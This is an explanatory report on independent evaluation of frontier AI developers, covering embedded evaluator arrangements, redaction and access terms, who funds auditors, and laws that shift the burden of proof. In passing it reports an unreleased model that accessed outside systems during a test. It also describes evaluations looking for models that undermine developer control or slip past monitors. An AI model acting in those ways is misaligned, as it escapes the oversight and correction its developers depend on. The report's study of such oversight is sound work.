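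METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It challenged redactions only when it thought they were quite important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An editor might cut such claims from any report, but outsiders can't check whether METR would have cut them if it hadn't needed the companies' cooperation.

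### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that METR's team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic wanted evaluators to study the material it keeps secret and publish their conclusions. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) summarizes the terms. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand.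 METR can tell the public whether it considers the redactions justified. Neely points out that Anthropic still decides what belongs in each category.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed had begun two months earlier, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Because METR had that right, the public knows that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

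Anthropic gives other evaluators narrower jobs. SecureBio, a nonprofit, reviews the biology chapter of its risk reports. The company is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and look for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training,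 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies | Risks from AI agents inside the companies | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Companies couldn't block the report but could leave silently | Companies could redact their own non-public information; METR reported this only if it was highly relevant |
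| METR at Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | Ongoing since October 2026 | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can redact in preset categories; METR can say whether it agrees |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models undermine control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Two reports | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | One report, with no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

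Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish those results. It will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see them.

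If Apollo is right that the worst risks come from models that only a company's staff can use, the ban on publishing those results means the public report will leave out the models that most need checking.

### Pre-approved colleagues and no Slack

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has already approved. If anyone else at OpenAI brings Apollo a concern, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would probably go elsewhere.

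Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and mistaken staff. It also lets OpenAI make an inconvenient statement much harder to use by declining to confirm it, since Apollo must then find other evidence. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits essential.

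Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

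In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive result would still be worth publishing if Apollo could say which missing evidence was responsible. A report saying only that Apollo found no subversion could easily mislead people.

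Apollo's pilot is closer to assurance level 2 in length than in access. Level 2 auditors would interview staff across the company and examine its safety practices as a whole.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The signatories set five conditions:

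- Evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no owner or other significant business among the leading AI companies. Their pay can't depend on what they find.
- Each company admits several organizations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies get a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
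- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even after reaching one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff. Companies may withhold sensitive customer data.

Transluce says its arrangement with OpenAI does not meet the last condition. The arrangement's ban on results about internal models also seems to conflict with the third. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity. Accepting weaker terms may still have been sensible, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but a company has less reason to meet a minimum standard if respected evaluators will work with it anyway.

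The third condition is also open to dispute. A signatory could reasonably see Anthropic's redactions of METR's autumn report as protecting critical intellectual property or as hiding facts the public needs. The letter doesn't name anyone to settle such disputes.

### Whether staff or access is scarcer

Some evaluators have long said that they are limited more by companies' reluctance to share information than by their own capacity. Some people at AI companies have answered that no outside organization was ready to do a full audit.

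Recent cases mostly support the evaluators' view that access limits them more than staffing does. More staff wouldn't let Apollo read OpenAI's Slack or publish an unconfirmed interview. The UK institute has a large budget and has tested many leading models, but Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British safety institute. METR needed only the equivalent of two and a half people for its autumn assessment, but it couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

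The companies' argument has some merit, though. METR described its October review of the misalignment claims as lightweight, and in the spring it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI would automate other fields as early as AI research. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to do the work themselves. Companies also need to know that a checker can keep secrets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but the risk grows as evaluators receive more of it.

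Access is scarcer than staff mainly because companies still offer so little of it. If they granted full access, staff would soon become the tighter limit. A permanent team of six for each of the four kinds of risk at each of the seven developers would require 168 people. That could be half of everyone in the field, and it doesn't include the people needed for governments, smaller developers or research on better tests.

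### Access, evidence and independence

Neither staff nor access guarantees a useful result. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point. An evaluator might spend months in a company's offices and learn only that its staff seem careful. By Popper's standard, the evaluator should have decided beforehand what would count against the company's safety claim, and then looked for it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

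Apollo Research wants developers to make specific claims that embedded evaluators can verify or falsify. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Cotra considers companies' current claims too imprecise for this and would have evaluators work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses, testing them in several ways and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then try the same methods, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge how well the evaluators had done their work.

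The two approaches suit different claims. Apollo's method needs a specific claim, such as "Nobody trained this model on data that rewards deception", whereas an evaluator checking "The risk is low" would have to choose what to investigate. Publication matters in both cases, though Cotra, who works at METR, acknowledges that it will be incomplete. For example, METR described its methods when it investigated the Hugging Face attack but didn't publish its prompts or code.

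Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

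The objection about authority is the strongest of these, because METR could not answer it through good conduct. The evidence on whether METR is too close to the companies it evaluates is mixed. METR has publicly called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But it also admitted to holding back some unflattering claims in the pilot with four companies, so readers can't tell from its published criticism how much it left out.

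Evaluators can also share a viewpoint without having any improper ties. OpenAI's first four assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so even if done well, they would not address emotional dependence on chatbots. Cotra says that scientists outside the AI industry would bring different habits of thought and have less to gain from fast progress. They can contribute only if the embedded evaluators are allowed to publish enough for them to work with.

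## Who pays the checker

METR takes no money from the companies it examines. In most industries, though, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who risk losing a client whenever they report bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. It describes a two-year experiment in India in which some polluting factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

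### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires an auditor to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of only about $480 for an audit, and some audits reportedly cost as little as $200. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800. Many auditors were probably making up some of their measurements.

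The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
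- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges rechecked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

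The new system cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The 0.21 estimate depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11,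 but those plants had long records of violations, so their high readings were probably genuine. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was over time, not randomized. The researchers also argue that the parts work only together. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could collect the higher fee without doing more work. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

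### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat system relied on readings that a second team could repeat, and some claims about AI can be checked the same way. If an evaluator tested a biological-weapons filter with a thousand prompts, a second team could resend a random 200, and the evaluator's pay could depend on how well the results matched. Repeating a fifth of a survey the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $8,000. But the claim that the risk from misalignment is low has no equivalent of a pollution reading. Two honest teams could disagree about it, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage each to guess what the other would write.

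Random assignment also works best with many auditors. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and only a few organizations can check for any one danger. An evaluator would soon be assigned the same developer again, and might go easy on it to keep the relationship pleasant. Each new evaluator would also need time to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in fields where learning this takes a lot of effort, such as financial auditing.

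In Gujarat, honest reports mattered because the regulator acted on them. It had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. An honest report about an AI company may change much less if nobody has the power to respond to it.

The failure of the original system may be more relevant to AI than the success of the reform. Although Gujarat certified auditors, limited how long they could serve a client, and had penalties for false reports, about three in ten readings were still false. An Illinois law will create a market with some of the same features. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. If auditors compete on price and nobody rechecks their work, they will have similar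 reasons to skimp on it.

### Who chooses and who can dismiss

Changing who pays may achieve little if the company still chooses its checker. The table compares seven ways of funding one.

| Who pays | Who selects the checker | Who can dismiss it | Likely bias or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | The company | Lenient findings |
| Donors | Donors decide whom to fund; the company decides whom to admit | Donors can withdraw money; the company can withdraw access | Attention to the risks donors care about; unpredictable income |
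| Government | Officials | Officials or legislators; the company can also refuse if no law obliges it to cooperate | Political pressure; difficulty matching industry pay |
| An industry pool | The pool's managers | The pool's managers; companies can also stop contributing | Influence of large contributors |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer | Neglect of harms the policy doesn't cover |
| Customers | The customers | The customers | Too little checking; private results |
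| Rival developers | The two companies | Either company | Exaggerated faults, or an understanding to go easy on each other |

### When the company pays

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. Even a very large auditor may therefore be lenient with a client that provides little of its revenue, perhaps because the partners who serve that client depend on it far more than the firm does.

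Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the companies they rate pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Another study examined a single agency that rated bundles of loans before the financial crisis. The team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, so some of the people who could rate the loans well were not issuing the ratings.

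After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides which firms may do this work, inspects and investigates them, and can fine them. Fees from public companies and brokers fund the board. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

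Some evidence suggests that the inspections help. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, though other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. In its 2023 inspections, the board still found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many risky ones to review. Oversight of this kind seems to make auditee-pays work better without removing the conflict of interest.

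In September 2026 Anthropic chose an auditee-pays arrangement for Accenture, one of its embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will attack models to find flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the money should come from a pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet.

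Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year, that would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. But Enron's fees were also a small part of Andersen's revenue. Accenture also has another interest in Anthropic's success. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and earns money by helping other organizations adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its business.

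The advantage of having developers pay for their own audits is that they have the most money. At $300,000 per expert per year, $200 million would fund about 670 experts for a year, more than the few hundred people who evaluated advanced AI full-time at the start of 2026.

### Donors

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organizer TED), several foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones.

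This last rule has become stricter. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule removes a conflict of interest, but it also excludes some of the people most likely to understand METR's work and have money to give.

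The companies let METR use their models for free, and the access probably matters more to METR than the money it saves. METR's standard test takes about 1,000 runs, which would cost less than $2,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price. METR's long tasks cost more than that average, but even at 50 times the price, METR could pay for the runs out of the $71 million it raised in 2026. Donations couldn't buy METR access to an unreleased model, because companies don't sell that access.

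Donations therefore change who pays METR, but AI companies still decide whether to give it access. In Gujarat, the researchers took decisions about both payment and access away from the plants. Anthropic chose METR as an embedded evaluator and can end the arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company coordinated outside assessments of GPT-5 in areas such as deception, hacking and laboratory work. Even when a company can't pay for a favorable report, it can invite evaluators it expects to be reasonable.

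METR's policy means donors pay for its embedded work at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear who pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for their embedded work at OpenAI.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, has a policy like METR's. It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026. AVERI gave the results to Google in confidence, and the public saw no safety score. This was a trial of a new testing method rather than a failed audit, but it shows that a checker can be financially independent of a company without telling the public what it found.

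Donors can also introduce bias. People who fund research on AI risk are often already worried about it, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might have trouble raising money. This would push its findings in the opposite direction from a developer's funding. METR has nevertheless agreed with Anthropic several times that a risk was low. Donors' interests may have more effect on which questions evaluators study, since a foundation worried about catastrophes is unlikely to pay for research on emotional dependence on chatbots.

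Funding can also depend heavily on a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that had given it $8.5 million in April 2025. Staff may wonder what a funder of that size wants to hear, even if it never interferes. Funding can also grow unevenly. METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and then raised more than four times as much from various donors in six months of 2026. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some extent, especially because pay at AI companies was rising fast.

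### Governments

A government can pay its own staff to test models, as Britain and the United States do, or hire outsiders. It doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill for money, and taxes are steadier than donations. Still, officials have reasons to prefer one result over another. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome news that a leading model is dangerous. After a disaster, the same officials might overstate a risk because they would get more blame for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm.

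Funding government testers doesn't give them authority over a model's release. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Hashim complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the public was still relying on "a private company grading its own homework". He argued that developers made the final decision about releasing a model, whatever government testers thought of it.

The researchers in Gujarat also tested whether more government inspections would help. In a companion report, Duflo and colleagues (2013) describe hiring recently retired staff of the regulator to inspect some plants more often, which roughly doubled visits from two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The analysis was preliminary,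 and a small effect remains possible. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a bigger testing budget will change how AI companies behave.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, meaning what it spends on long-lived assets such as data centers. They put this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for each leading company in 2025, so the contributions would be:

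- $19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million
- $100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

These contributions would pay for a lot of checking. Permanent teams covering all four kinds of risk at one developer would need 24 people and cost $7.2 million a year, at $300,000 per person. The smallest contribution would cover those teams, a $1.9 million laboratory trial like Active Site's, and ten surveys the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The largest would almost cover 24 people at each of the seven leading developers.

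These sums depend on what experts earn. If evaluators had to pay $600,000 a year to compete with AI companies, 24 people would cost $14.4 million, more than the smallest contribution. There may also be too few experts to hire in the next few years, whatever the salary. Still, the proposed rate is low, and leading developers could probably afford a much larger pool. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture, four times the largest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's example.

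Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, even if it trains some of the most powerful models. The cloud company would then owe most of the money. A charge based on what each developer spends on computing, whether it rents or owns, would avoid this.

Companies could also stay out of a voluntary fund while benefiting from the trust it created, or threaten to leave after a harsh report. If seven companies contributed equally, one departure would cost the fund a seventh of its income. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, start the fund. This would provide money quickly, but the companies could then influence the first rules about who qualifies as an assessor.

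Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors rotate between companies after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation isn't enough if clients still hire their auditors. An auditor who has to leave one plant still wants a reputation for leniency to attract the next. Rotation makes more sense when a fund assigns the work, although new assessors would lack some of what the old ones had learned about the company.

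Brundage has suggested pooled funding too, and a simpler rule, "auditees can pay but not select", under which the company would pay a checker that someone else had picked. To work as it did in Gujarat, this would also need a fee set in advance, since a company that could negotiate the fee could still punish a checker it disliked. Random rechecks would matter as well, because a guaranteed fee gives a checker no reason to work hard.

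### Insurers, customers and rivals

Insurers have paid for safety inspections since the nineteenth century. In 1865 a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person and injured several others. Koivula and Tlaie recount that more than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, and that this was the beginning of Germany's TÜV inspection organizations. An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to want honest inspections. Insurers could offer lower premiums to AI developers that pass a credible assessment.

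An insurer cares only about the losses it has to cover. Suppose a policy pays at most $100 million, and a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The flaw's expected harm is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it wouldn't spend more than that to find the flaw. Developers also have little reason to buy insurance against harms they can't be made to pay for. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would need strong liability laws, and they acknowledge that AI accidents could be much more widespread than car accidents.

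Customers could pay for checks, much as some investors pay for credit ratings. They want to know about a product's faults before they buy it, so they have little reason to prefer a flattering report. But each customer would rather let another pay, and a customer who does pay may keep the results private to gain an advantage over competitors. Customers would also spend too little on checking for dangers to other people. A company that buys a chatbot for its office has no commercial reason to find out whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

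Rival developers have the expertise and computing power that most outsiders lack, and a commercial reason to find each other's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly tested each other's models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the companies hoped to find blind spots in their own testing. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that the industry needed to set a standard for such cooperation even though companies compete for users and talent.

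The two companies needed permission to test each other's models, and each knew that the other would publish its findings. This gave both a reason to be fair but also to be lenient. A company that published a damaging report could expect one in return, or could lose its access. Rivals are also poor judges of beliefs they share, because if every leading developer uses similar training methods and tests, none of them gains much by showing that these are inadequate.

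## Laws and rewards that shift the cost of proof

People can usually make a claim first and provide evidence later, no matter who pays to have it checked. Some laws require the evidence first, and others make companies disclose what they know. Governments, courts and stock markets can also reward people who show that a company's claim is false.

### Evidence before the advertisement

American advertisers need evidence before they make a factual claim about a product. MLM Law Library traces this rule to the Federal Trade Commission's 1972 decision about Pfizer, which had advertised that a sunburn treatment numbed the nerves. The commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but established that an advertiser breaks the law by making a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim turns out to be true.

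Before publishing an advertisement, an advertiser has to work out what a reasonable customer would understand from it, including anything it only implies, and gather evidence for all of that. If the commission investigates, it can win by showing that the evidence was inadequate when the advertisement ran, without having to refute the claim.

The amount of evidence the FTC requires from an advertiser depends on the claim. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least the tests it mentions. For other claims, the commission considers how much harm a false claim would do, how much good a true one would do, what the evidence would cost, and what experts consider reasonable. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about a product's safety features.

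The advertiser pays for the evidence, and taxpayers pay for enforcement. The rule covers only objective claims, so a company can avoid the cost of evidence by being vague. A vendor needs evidence to advertise that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but not to advertise that it cares deeply about safety. It is also unclear whether a long risk report, written partly for regulators and researchers, counts as advertising.

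The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that strict evidence rules can deprive customers of useful information. Its example is health claims for cereals, which led competing companies to tell customers more about their food. The claims would have done little harm if wrong and had a large benefit if right. This is a good argument for accepting weaker evidence for claims about a chatbot's spelling than for claims about its biological-weapons filter, and FTC policy already allows for that difference.

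### Approval before sale

Drug companies have a heavier duty, because they can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A company tests the drug in laboratories and animals, gets permission to test it on people, and usually runs a series of increasingly large trials. FDA staff then examine the data and may inspect the trial sites. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

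The company pays for all the trials. Researchers estimated that the median decisive trial for drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 cost $19 million, ten times as much as Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. The company also pays the FDA more than $4 million for most applications, but it can't choose its reviewers or take its business elsewhere.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had harmed patients more than it helped them. Critics replied that other causes had contributed to the fall and that some of the missing drugs wouldn't have worked. Harm from delay is hard to see, because patients rarely know which unapproved drug would have helped them.

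Approval would be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A drug stays the same after its trials and has a stated purpose, whereas developers update their models often and customers use them for almost anything. If every update required a new trial, a developer might postpone a fix that would make its model safer.

Heavy duties also favor large companies, because much of the cost of evidence is the same whatever the company's size. A $1.9 million trial would take 19% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 million, but only 0.04% if it is $5 billion. Legislators can exempt small developers, but then nobody has to check a small developer's dangerous model. The advertising rule avoids part of this problem because a startup that can't afford the evidence may still sell its product without making the claim.

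### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, so missing evidence counts against the operator.

An AI developer might start by claiming that releasing a model won't cause a biological catastrophe. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that filters would stop anyone from extracting it. The second argument depends on further claims, such as that every conversation passes through the filters and that attackers can't easily get around them, and each of these needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then see which conclusion would fail if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

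OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, whereas an oil company submits its safety case to a regulator.

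Even an outside reader may miss the flaws in a safety case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. The manufacturer had done the paperwork without looking hard for reasons the plane might be dangerous, and the independent adviser had not examined the work properly.

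### California and New York

California's SB 53, the first American state law on the most advanced AI models, relies mainly on disclosure. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though they may lawfully report that none did. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required outside audits.

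The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's miscount of its staff survey, for example, would probably be lawful if it was an honest mistake. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, California's attorney general can't win just by showing that a developer had too little evidence for its claim.

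The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to the California State Assembly, legislators reduced it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill. A large developer that skipped a $1.9 million trial and falsely reported running it would be $900,000 better off even if the attorney general caught the lie and won the maximum penalty, apart from any damage to the developer's reputation. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller developers of advanced models, but the law's penalty section covers only large ones.

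A LessWrong commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that companies might avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since any statement might later seem misleading. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, and large developers can't stay completely silent because they have to publish their assessments. They could still say less in interviews and blog posts, where they have often been franker.

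New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments in March brought the act close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every developer of an advanced model must publish, including the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A customer would find this useful, but little of it would help anyone check whether the model is safe.

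New York, unlike California, gives a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could ask for more useful evidence as tests improve, without waiting for a new law.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its voluntary *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the European rules and California's, so a developer can use some of the same evidence for both.

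A company that signs the code has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked early enough and couldn't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

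Specialists are scarce, so a company might honestly fail to find a suitable evaluator. But it could also offer unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable had applied. The exception for similar models avoids repeated work. However, the developer is the first to judge whether two models are similar, and a small change in training can have unexpected effects.

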